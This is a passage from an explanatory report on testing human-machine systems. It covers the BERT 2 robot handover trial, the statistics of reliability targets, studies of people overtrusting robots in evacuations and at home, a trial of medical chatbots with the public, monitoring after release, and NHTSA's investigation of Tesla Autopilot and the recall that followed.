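| 3. Hand over if the person is ready | 88 of 98 passed | 446 of 446 passed | 88.0% |
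| 4. Reach a decision in time | 93 of 93 passed | 499 of 500 passed | 100% |
| 5. Release, refuse or time out | 93 of 93 passed | 499 of 500 passed | 99.8% |
| 6. Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 25 of 25 passed | 500 of 500 passed | Not modelled |
| 7. Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 passed | 437 of 500 passed | Not modelled |
| 8. Stay below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 passed | Never exercised | Not modelled |

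Requirements 4 and 5 failed only once, because of the software crash. The control program could not connect to the robot's motion planner in time and had no instructions for handling the error. A fault that occurs once in 500 handovers has an 82% chance of not appearing in a trial of 100, so simulation was the better way to find it. The simulation might have caused the crash by overloading the computer, so the crash may never happen on the real robot. Even so, the team recommended adding a way to recover from such errors.

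The robot sometimes violated requirement 7 by moving too fast when it reset itself, presumably depending on its starting position. The paper's table lists 78 passes and 20 failures for this requirement in the trial. The text instead gives 78 as the number of violations, but the table fits its description of the problem as occasional. The same fault appeared in 63 of the 500 simulations. Nobody had tuned the simulator to reproduce it, so this agreement is better evidence than the matching success rates.

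Requirement 3 can become several different tests, depending on how "ready" is defined. In the trial, "ready" described what the volunteer was doing, so a missed pull counted as a failure. In simulation, it meant that all three sensor readings were right, so a missed pull did not count. As a result, the robot passed every test in simulation but failed ten in the trial.

The same definition undermines the results for requirement 2, which is important for safety. The volunteers never exercised it because they had practised and were trying to succeed. The simulated person also cooperated in every run. So in the 53 passes, the sensors were wrong and the robot refused to give the leg to someone who was ready. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that this check covers only the robot's high-level control and ignores sensor errors.

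The formal result of 100% adds little, because the modelled person was always ready too. Webster and colleagues also assumed that a sensor would never mistake an unready person for a ready one, because no such error had occurred in the trial. Yet they state elsewhere that the trial could not measure how often this error occurs. None of the three results shows whether BERT 2 would drop the leg if someone reached for it and then looked away.

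Volunteers often came within 10 cm of the robot, but the simulated person never did in 500 runs. To test Requirement 8's speed limit in simulation, engineers would have to make the simulated person stand or reach closer.

### Whether the robot missed the 95% target

Webster and colleagues conclude that BERT 2 meets the 60% target but not the 95% target. If all 100 handovers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 80% to 93%, which supports both conclusions.

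However, the handovers came from only ten people, and volunteers 4 and 8 had seven of the 12 failures. To find out how the robot would perform with people in general, it is better to treat each person's score as one observation. The scores have a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 1.40, so the interval is

8.8 ± 2.26 × 1.40/√10 = 8.8 ± 1.0,

or about 78% to 98%. The multiplier 2.26 comes from the t-distribution, which allows for the small number of people. This interval includes 95%, so the trial does not firmly establish that the robot misses the factory target.

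The upper limit is approximate, because four volunteers had perfect scores and the formula assumes that scores vary evenly around the mean. Another approach uses the design effect from the previous section. The variance between volunteers was about 1.85 times what chance alone would produce if everyone had the same success rate. The 100 handovers therefore provide about as much information as 54 independent ones, which gives an interval of about 77% to 94%, just excluding 95%.

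BERT 2 probably misses the 95% target, but the evidence is weaker than it would seem if the 100 handovers were treated as independent. A factory would still have good reason to reject the robot, because none of the three intervals comes close to showing that it meets the target. All three intervals are above 60%, so we can be confident that the robot meets the 60% target with trained, cooperative people like the volunteers. If a larger group had the same mean and spread, 18 people would be enough to rule out 95% with the t-distribution method.

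An average can also hide a serious problem for one user. Volunteer 8 succeeded in only six of ten handovers, despite being a robotics researcher. The requirement does not specify whether 95% applies to all handovers together or to each person, which would matter in a factory with a few regular workers.

### Later uses of the method

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the BERT 2 trial with new volunteers. Webster and colleagues have made the original recordings public, organised by participant, so other researchers can check the analysis.

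Later work has mostly applied the method to other machines. Schwammberger and colleagues outlined how to combine proofs about traffic rules with simulations of automated cars, but left physical tests for later. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) added physical tests, using five small robots that carry items around a public cloakroom. One rule was that the robots must never enter the area in front of a fire exit.

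Abeywickrama and colleagues ran 1,000 simple simulations, ten detailed ones and five trials with real robots, and built formal models from the simulation data. All the methods showed that the robots broke the rule. In the real trials, robots were in the forbidden area for an average of 73 seconds out of 200, compared with 46 in the detailed simulations. They attribute such differences to the robots' random movements and small inaccuracies in the simulator, but considered it too expensive to run enough real trials to check.

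The formal models came from the simulations, so agreement between the two is again not independent confirmation. The real trials are stronger evidence. An external camera system tracked the robots, whereas the speed and distance checks in the BERT 2 trial relied on the robot's own sensors. But no people took part in the swarm tests, so they do not show what would happen when visitors walked among the robots to collect their coats.

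### Resolving a disagreement

*Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a process similar to Webster and colleagues' for a robot and a person who assemble parts together. Engineers revise the human model, the rules of the interaction or the limits on timing, and stop when these no longer need to change. But a model can stop changing because it fits one group of volunteers well, and still be wrong about the next group. The following procedure therefore ends with a check on new people:

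1. Confirm that all the methods measure the same thing. In the BERT 2 study, "ready" had different meanings, and the same error rate applied to a whole handover in one place and to a single reading in another.
2. Compare the causes of failure as well as the totals. Before tuning, the simulation had 80 successes and the trial had 88, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the simulated robot had dropped the leg 20 times, and the real one only twice.
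3. Run the cheapest test that could explain the difference. Having the robot carry the leg 100 times with nobody receiving it showed that the simulator exaggerated the drops.
4. Base each change on a measurement where possible. A force sensor in the leg could have shown how hard people pulled, so the team would not have had to choose a minimum force by trial and error.
5. Stop changing the models and test their predictions on new people, as when validating a simulated person. If the predictions fail, use the new results to improve the models, then recruit another group for the next check.

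Repeating the task with another ten volunteers would be a weak test, because the first group varied so much that any average success rate above about 74% would be compatible with the original result. The team could learn more by changing the robot. For example, if engineers made the pressure check more sensitive, the model would predict a success rate of up to 94.8%, with hardly any missed pulls. A trial with new volunteers could show whether the missed pulls disappeared. Some volunteers should receive no training, and some should look away or let go partway through, so that the trial tests requirement 2, which the first trial did not.

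A team may run out of time or money before it can explain every difference between its results. Webster and colleagues suggest that if three methods give reliabilities of 92%, 93% and 98%, the team can report that the system is at least 92% reliable. That claim is too strong if the figures are only estimates. If the 92% came from 100 independent trials, the true rate could be as low as 85%. The team should report each result with its own uncertainty and state which kind of test produced it. *ETA* (2026), which concerns AI agents that control robots, similarly separates evidence that the software connects to a robot, that individual movements work on the real machine and that the robot can complete a whole task. It does not count success in simulation as evidence of any of these.

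## Testing the information that people rely on

The requirements in the BERT 2 study covered what the robot did with a table leg, but not what people would do if the robot told them something false. A robot can make every movement correctly and still cause harm through the information it gives. For example, a restaurant robot might safely bring a meal to the right table but show the wrong dish name on its screen, and a customer with a nut allergy might eat the meal. Or the screen might be right, but the customer might not look at it.

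### Accuracy, reliance and recovery

Testing an information source takes three measurements: how often the source is wrong, how often people follow it when it is wrong, and how often those people recover before the mistake causes harm. If e, f and r stand for these three rates, the share of uses that end in an uncorrected error is

e × f × (1 − r).

The table gives invented figures for two robots that direct visitors around a hospital.

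| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong directions, as a share of all uses | 5% | 3% |
| Visitors who follow wrong directions | 40% | 90% |
| Visitors who set off the wrong way, as a share of all uses | 2% | 2.7% |
| Of these, visitors who turn back in time | 25% | 60% |
| Visitors who miss their appointment, as a share of all uses | 1.5% | 1.1% |

Robot B is more accurate than robot A but sends more people the wrong way. It would send fewer than robot A only if visitors followed fewer than two-thirds of its wrong directions. However, robot B's visitors recover more often after going the wrong way, perhaps because it also gives them a map, so fewer of them miss their appointments. A team that measured accuracy and reliance but not recovery would wrongly choose robot A.

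The three rates can also affect each other. People who rarely see a source fail have less reason to check it, so a software update that lowers e may raise f. A value of f from before the update may then be too low. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that people may give a robot less input as they come to trust its autonomy.

Ignoring correct information can be as harmful as following incorrect information. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, give the example of someone who doubts a home robot and so refuses to take their medication when it reminds them. Researchers should also measure how often people follow a source when it is right. If visitors follow 60% of robot A's correct directions and 95% of robot B's, the gap between following correct and incorrect directions is 20 percentage points for A and five for B. Robot A's visitors are better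 at spotting its mistakes, but they also ignore 40% of its correct directions. A general warning not to trust either robot might make visitors follow fewer directions, correct or incorrect, without helping anyone find the right ward.

### Displays that hide the machine's mode

Many machines respond differently to the same button depending on their current mode. Mode confusion occurs when a person believes the machine is in one mode but it is in another. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann proposed a formal test for this problem. It checks whether the display lets the user predict the machine's next mode.

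An invented hospital delivery robot shows how such a test works. It has one button, one light and three modes:

- When the robot is driving, the light is green. Pressing the button pauses it.
- When someone has paused the robot, the light is amber. Pressing the button makes it drive.
- When the robot is waiting for a person to move out of its way, the light is also amber. Pressing the button pauses it. Otherwise it drives on by itself once the path is clear.

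A nurse who sees the amber light and wants the robot to stay where it is might press the button. The robot stays if it was waiting, but drives off if a colleague had already paused it.

One way to write the requirement is

if d(s) = d(s′), then d(next(s, a)) = d(next(s′, a)),

where s and s′ are any two states of the machine, d is what the display shows, and next(s, a) is the state that follows s after an action or event a. In words, if two states look the same, the same action must lead to states that also look the same. A model checker can compare every such pair. Here it would find that "paused" and "waiting" both look amber, but that pressing the button leads to green from one and amber from the other.

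Giving the waiting mode its own colour solves the problem in this example. A real machine has far more states than a display can show, so the check is most useful for finding which states can safely share a signal.

The formula is strict because it doesn't account for what people remember. A nurse who paused the robot a moment ago knows why the light is amber, but the next nurse to walk past does not. A fuller check adds a second model, of what the person believes, and searches for any sequence of events after which that belief doesn't match the machine's actual state. Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* applies model checking to this kind of problem.

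The model of the person's beliefs is an assumption, which researchers can test with a simple user study. They could show 40 nurses the robot with its amber light on and ask what it will do next and what the button will do. If 12 of them think the button always stops the robot, engineers should add that belief to the model and run the check again. They may then decide to replace the button with separate "stop" and "go" buttons.

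User data can also reveal failures in a display that has passed the formal check. A new colour makes the modes distinguishable in the model, but people may not know what it means or may be looking elsewhere. A trial can measure how often people press the button in the wrong mode and how quickly they react when the robot moves. These measurements give the values of f and r for this display.

### A robot guide in a staged fire

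In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it perform badly. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a meeting room to fill in a survey and read an article. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

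Nobody had told the volunteers there would be an emergency. While they were in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot. Of these, 13 had seen it guide efficiently and 13 had seen it take the roundabout route, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, slides by Wagner, one of the researchers. Because each group had only 13 people, the true share who would follow the robot after seeing it fail could be as low as 79%, at 95% confidence.

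Another 16 volunteers took part in exploratory tests with more obvious failures. In some of these, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room and a researcher said that it had broken down. In the most extreme version, the robot directed six people during the emergency to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reports that two of them squeezed in, two stood waiting with the robot and two left through the emergency exit. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three used the marked exit. By these counts, nine of the other ten people in the exploratory tests followed the robot.

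The main result is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it first appears. The back exit may have been a good one, and Gizmodo points out that people could reasonably have assumed the robot was programmed to choose the best route. The experiment therefore measured whether people follow a robot that was wrong earlier, not whether they follow it while it is wrong. Only the six people sent to the dark room received clearly bad directions. Two followed them, which gives a 95% confidence interval for f of about 4% to 78%.

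Most of the volunteers were students, and they had already spent several minutes following the robot at the researchers' request. Wagner's slides also report low scores for realism, so some volunteers may have guessed that the fire was staged. But the slides mention a noticeable change in how confused people felt, and most volunteers missed the exit sign because they were focused on the robot. The sign was correct and in plain view, and it would have passed a test that checked only its position and brightness.

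### Later evacuations, real and virtual

In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm during experiments with a total of 112 unsuspecting people. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95.28% followed it. This percentage matches 101 of 106 people, so it probably excludes a few participants. The study tested a much larger group under several conditions, and it supports the finding that people readily follow a robot during an alarm. It did not directly repeat the 2016 comparison between a robot that had guided people well and one that had guided them badly.

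Virtual experiments initially gave different results. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people navigate a virtual maze and choose whether to use a robot as a guide. Wagner's slides also describe a virtual office evacuation with 114 participants. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, participants in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers had expected the same result in the real building.

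A team that relied on those simulations would have greatly underestimated f. Wagner concludes that virtual tests may miss the visceral side of such situations. Virtual tests did work well for an earlier question, whether people could understand the robot's signals. Results were consistent across the 196 people who saw the robots virtually, the 128 who saw them remotely and the 48 who saw them in person. The robot's movement alone did not communicate directions well enough, a changing sign was very effective at close range, and several arms made instructions easy to understand. It seems that people can understand a signal on a screen and still respond to it differently in a smoky corridor.

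More immersive simulations may narrow the gap. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered study that repeated a physical evacuation experiment in a matching virtual-reality building. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot corresponded closely in the two versions. This is encouraging for teams that can't stage a physical evacuation, but the study compared virtual reality with another experiment, not with a real fire. It also covered only one kind of task, and the pedestrian studies in the section on trials found large differences between virtual and real behaviour.

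The virtual experiments also show how much reliance can depend on what the robot says. In some versions, the robot apologised for its poor guidance or promised to do better. According to Wagner's slides, trust in the robot was about 23% when this message came straight after the mistake, and about 70% when it came just before people chose an exit. In one version, the robot said it had fixed its camera after having trouble seeing, which people had no way to check. If the camera still doesn't work, the message raises f without changing e, so designers should test an apology as carefully as they test directions.

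### A faulty robot at home

Salem and colleagues studied reliance in a real house at the University of Hertfordshire, in an experiment first reported in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015). Forty people aged 19 to 60 each came for lunch with a friend, who was supposedly late, and met the friend's robot instead. The robot worked properly for some of them, but for the rest it carried out their selections incorrectly and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

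The robot then made unusual requests. It asked the visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, using a password the robot gave them for the friend's account. Participants rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy, but they were no less willing to do what it asked.

A questionnaire about trust would therefore have been a poor substitute for measuring f. Researchers often rely on such questionnaires, but they don't always use the same ones. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (De Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles and found that ten did not define trust and nine measured it with the researchers' own questions. Ratings can help explain why people follow a robot, but estimating risk requires counting how many people followed it.

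The Hertfordshire study's finding of no difference in compliance is less certain than its finding of a difference in ratings. If 90% of people obey a working robot and 70% obey a faulty one, an experiment with 20 people in each group will detect the difference only about a third of the time. The study can therefore rule out a very large fall in compliance but not a moderate one.

The experimental setting may also have influenced what participants did. Salem and colleagues sorted participants' explanations into categories and found that 26 people (65%) described following instructions without much thought, six expressed regret and eight mentioned that they were in an experiment. The last figure could be too low because nobody asked about it directly. Some people saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, and some mentioned Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. People who poured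 juice into a plant because the university seemed to want it might not do so at a friend's house.

One way to avoid this problem is to study people who don't know they are in an experiment. Wagner's slides describe a study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door, shortly after the students had received a security warning. When the robot had an excuse for coming in, 80% opened the door. Fifteen people later said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in. Obedience to an experimenter can't explain this, although politeness or curiosity might.

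Ethics rules limit how much risk such research can involve. Salem and colleagues note that trust requires something to be at stake, but that a review board is unlikely to approve a truly risky scenario. The evacuation study did receive approval to stage a surprise emergency with artificial smoke. Researchers can therefore create some urgency, as long as the danger is not real.

### Medical chatbots and the people who use them

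The robot studies suggest that people follow machines too readily, but with medical chatbots the larger problem may be that good information doesn't inform users' decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in the scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each had to consult a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly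 internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares these results with the models' responses in conversations with participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right course of action, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
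| Relevant condition mentioned in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Participants using the models were right about the course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

About a quarter to a third of the conversations gave the participant no correct condition to consider. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information, though the user added more symptoms later in seven of these. The error rate e therefore depended on the information the model received. It was about 5% when the model received the doctors' full description and about 31% when it relied on what people chose to mention.

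The rest of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, because participants included one in their final answer at most about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. The conditions that participants listed were only slightly better, at 38.7% correct. Participants had trouble picking out the correct suggestions, which is a different failure from trusting every suggestion.

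### Why the cheaper tests missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether two common kinds of test would have predicted these results. The first was a set of 236 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, matched to the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

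The second test replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the human results. They also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

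The simulation could still have been useful if it had shown which scenarios people would find difficult, but it gave little indication of this. The researchers fitted a line to predict people's accuracy in each scenario from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference in the simulated patients' accuracy between scenarios predicted a ten-point difference in people's accuracy. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For the conditions, they were −0.17 for Llama 3 and −0.01 for the other two models. Each line is based on only ten scenarios, so a modest relationship could exist, but the margins of error for the conditions exclude a slope of 1.

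The trial has its own limits. Participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache may describe it better than someone who has read about one, or may be too frightened to describe it well. The scenarios covered common conditions, and the researchers added the tests that did not involve people after registering their plan.

The models are also old, because the conversations took place between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. On their own, the three models already identified conditions in about 95% of cases on average, so more medical knowledge could add at most about five percentage points. Participants using the models scored about 60 points lower. A newer model could narrow that gap by asking about missing symptoms or giving one clear recommendation, but only a trial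 with people can show how much.

### Robots that use language models

A robot with a language model could have both problems, because people may follow it down a corridor, as in the evacuation study, and it depends on what they tell it, as in the chatbot trial. The evacuation robot had a hidden operator and the chatbots had no bodies, so neither study gives a value of f for such a machine. Wang and colleagues list maintaining an appropriate level of user trust among the challenges for these robots. They also describe the research as largely exploratory, with widely varying measures, which makes it hard to apply a reliance rate from one study to another.

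Measuring e is also harder. In the chatbot trial, two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. An engineer who gets a correct answer to one scripted question therefore learns little about how the model will answer the next user. In the machine tests, engineers should ask the same question many times and in many people's words, ideally using messages recorded in a small pilot study.

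### Joining the two kinds of test

A home robot that reminds people to take their tablets can serve as an example of how to combine machine tests with a user study. Salem and colleagues warn that a malfunctioning robot might repeat a reminder for the same dose, and that a person with dementia might then take an overdose. A joint test could go as follows:

1. Run the robot's software through thousands of reminders and count each type of error. Include the false or incomplete things that users tell it.
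2. Choose the errors that could cause harm, and program the robot to reproduce them with the same words, timing and display.
3. Give each participant a series of correct reminders, followed by one error. Use dummy tablets, and have people put them in a cup instead of swallowing them.
4. Record whether participants follow the error and whether they correct it in time. Ask them for their reasons afterwards.
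5. Multiply the rates for each type of error, and put the results into the risk estimate or the formal model.
6. Measure reliance again when an update changes how often the robot is wrong or how it speaks.

The third step matters because people learn from errors. If the robot gets one in 100 reminders wrong at home but one in four wrong in the study, participants will soon start checking everything, and the study will underestimate f. Limiting each person to one error avoids this but requires more participants. Telling participants beforehand that the robot may make mistakes also makes them check more, so the team should treat the measured f as a low estimate.

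The following invented results show how the calculation can change a team's priorities.

| Robot's error | Rate in machine tests | People who follow it | Corrected in time | Uncorrected errors per 10,000 reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing when a dose is due | 2% | 60% | 50% | 60 |
| Repeats a reminder after the dose | 1% | 40% | 25% | 30 |
| Names the wrong medicine | 0.2% | 90% | 10% | 16 |

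In the machine tests, the robot named the wrong medicine a fifth as often as it repeated a reminder. When people's responses are counted, wrong names lead to about half as many uncorrected errors as repeated reminders do. The gap narrows because hardly anyone questions a wrong name. If taking the wrong medicine is also more dangerous, the team should probably fix that error first. A label on the box that people can check against the robot's words might help more of them correct the error, at little cost.

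These figures should be reported with ranges. If 24 of 60 participants follow the repeated reminder, the 95% confidence interval for f is about 28% to 53%. That uncertainty alone puts the result between 21 and 40 per 10,000. The recovery rate, r, is even less certain because only the 24 people who followed the error had a chance to correct it. If six of them did, the interval for r is about 10% to 47%.

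Some participants should also receive the same wrong reminder more than once. As with the missed alarms, if each person sees the error only once, the average can't show whether the same people would obey every time.

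## Checking after release whether people behave as assumed

A user study usually records how people behave in their first hours with a machine. Owners may use it every day for years, and their behaviour can change enough to undermine a proof or simulation, even if the software stays the same.

### Why the evidence goes out of date

Kress-Gazit and colleagues call this process mutual adaptation, because the person and the machine each adjust to the other. Besides growing less cautious, people may show less emotion as the novelty wears off. A robot that relies on facial expressions to detect confusion could therefore work well in a trial but miss confused customers a year later.

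The adjustments can also reinforce each other. If a restaurant robot always stops for people, regular customers may learn to walk straight in front of it, so the robot stops more often and meals arrive late. If the staff then raise its speed, the customers who count on it to stop will be in more danger. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest that driving cultures may similarly differ around the world because local habits emerge from repeated encounters between drivers. A trial in which each volunteer meets the robot once can't show which habits will form.

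The group of users can also change. The first buyers of a machine may be enthusiasts who read the manual, while later users may include people who rent it for a day. A change in average behaviour after release could come from individual users changing how they behave or from different people using the machine, so the team should analyse new and experienced users separately.

### Monitoring an assumption step by step

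The invented results for a robot that hands over cups can serve as an example. In that trial, 25 of 200 people (12.5%) pulled before the robot was ready, which led to an estimate of one wrong release in 1,600 handovers. The team could check the figure in use as follows:

1. Turn the assumption into something the robot can record. "Most people wait" becomes "the wrist sensor registers a pull before the 'ready' announcement in about 12.5% of handovers".
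2. Record the total number of handovers and the software version, because a count of early pulls means little without them.
3. Set thresholds for action before release. With 1,000 handovers a week to different customers, chance alone would push an unchanged rate above 15% only about once in two years. The team could investigate at 15%, and have the robot put cups on the table instead at 18%, the top of the range from the trial.
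4. Watch and interview customers to find out why the rate has changed.
5. Put the new behaviour into the formal model and the simulated person, and repeat the trial with experienced users. If early pulls have risen to 25%, the estimate doubles to one wrong release in 800.
6. After changing the robot, use the same measurement to check whether people's behaviour has changed too.

If the same regulars account for most of the handovers, the weekly rate will vary more, and the team will need wider thresholds or more data.

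### What monitors and field tests can detect

*Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to collect such evidence. A runtime monitor can check the robot's record of events during use or afterwards. It gives precise information, but only about the runs that occurred.

Engineers might replay recorded early pulls in their own simulator, test a second robot in the restaurant while the first one serves customers, or test the first robot itself, for example by delaying its announcement for some customers. This last option is the most realistic, but Caldas and colleagues warn that it can create safety, security and privacy problems. Unlike volunteers in a trial, customers have also not agreed to take part in an experiment.

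None of these methods records what a person intended. In a crash in Texas, a Tesla Model 3 hit a home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the car's driver-assistance system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The pedal reading alone doesn't show whether the driver wanted to speed up or mistook the accelerator for the brake. Engineers would need to know which, because the two cases call for different remedies.

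### The attentive driver as an assumption

Driver assistance is the best-documented case of an assumption about people that proved wrong after release. These systems, classed as Level 2 on the 0 to 5 scale of driving automation, steer the car and control its speed but rely on the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the driver's attention is the assumption, and any guarantee of safety depends on it.

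Carmakers can't measure attention directly, so they monitor substitutes for it.

| Part of the assumption | What the car can measure | What the measurement can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's hands are on the wheel | Turning force on the steering wheel | A weight attached to the wheel |
| The driver is watching the road | Direction of the eyes and head | A phone in the line of sight, or a wandering mind |
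| The driver knows whether the car is steering | Steering or braking after the system switches off | What the driver believed beforehand |
| The driver will act in time | Time from a visible hazard to braking | Whether the driver saw the hazard and expected the car to brake |

Controlled takeover studies test the last part by letting the automation drive, introducing a hazard that it won't handle, and timing the driver's response. Recording where drivers look helps distinguish those who missed the hazard from those who saw it and waited. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues on the danger of drivers seeing a hazard but waiting to respond. Drivers may therefore not be ready to brake even when a camera confirms that their eyes are on the road.

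Researchers also record people driving in ordinary traffic. The NTSB cites numerous studies in which drivers did more unrelated things, such as using a phone, with Level 2 assistance than without it. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that a carmaker's later system, which could steer for longer without interruption, led drivers to do considerably more of these things than its earlier one, so the assumption about driver behavior became less accurate as the system improved.

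Another study, by Mueller and colleagues (2025), followed drivers whose systems required hands on the wheel. The drivers received a first warning for taking their hands off every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. In an earlier survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving. The survey relied on owners' own accounts, but the warnings, which come from recorded behaviour, also suggest that drivers leave more to the system than they should.

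### The Autopilot investigation

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed or distance from the car ahead. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes between 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts most of the relevant ones into three groups:

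- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145, the car lost grip, for example on a wet road.
- In 111, the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the speed control stayed on.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, the agency could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, for five to ten seconds in 40, for two to five seconds in 42 and for less than two seconds in eight. At 70 mph, a car covers about 155 metres in five seconds. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

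These figures don't measure how often Autopilot users stop paying attention, because drivers who looked up and braked in time don't appear in a collection of crashes. But they show that the monitoring was inadequate, because the drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement and still crashed into things they should have seen. As early as 2022, NHTSA had asked Tesla for the evidence behind how long it let drivers keep their hands off the wheel (Insurance Journal, 2022).

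The accidental overrides are a case of mode confusion. In 43 of the 55 that NHTSA examined in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's steering had switched off the automatic steering. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted manual steering, whereas the other manufacturers' systems it tested let drivers correct the steering and then resumed. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak monitoring of the driver with a system that drivers could use in many situations.

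Tesla has repeatedly said that Autopilot doesn't make a car self-driving and is meant for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel, according to Insurance Journal (2024). But telling drivers to pay attention doesn't ensure that they behave as assumed. NHTSA holds that driver misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", as quoted in The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*. NHTSA has the stronger argument, because Tesla could have predicted this misuse and had records of it.

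### The recall and what happened next

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, nearly all of those it had sold in the United States. Its filing accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", although the company said it did not concur with the agency's analysis, Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards* reports. The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

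- An optional setting makes an accidental steering override switch off the speed control as well, so that the car slows down noticeably.
- Away from highways, the car checks attention more strictly as it approaches traffic controls.
- The car monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot starts.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings lose access to Autopilot for a week.
- On two models, warnings are larger and higher on the screen.

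In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the software update for recalled cars was enough. It had already found 20 crashes in updated cars, nine of them frontal. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began. The setting meant to prevent accidental overrides was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could change it while driving.

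The 20 crashes in updated cars over just more than four months amount to fewer than five a month. In the last year of the earlier review, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 18 a month. But differences between the two periods and counts could account for some or all of this apparent fall. The count for updated cars was preliminary, the cars received the update at different times, and nobody outside Tesla knows how far people drove with Autopilot on.

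NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing information, including weekly mileage with and without the update and the number of hands-on-wheel warnings. It also asked whether Tesla had tested the changes with human participants. Tesla first responded in July 2024 and asked NHTSA to keep the entire response confidential, so NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) states that no public version is available. Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Tesla of trying "to do the least possible remedy", according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*.

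By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention. As of late 2026, NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion on whether the update works.

### Two crashes with a camera on the driver

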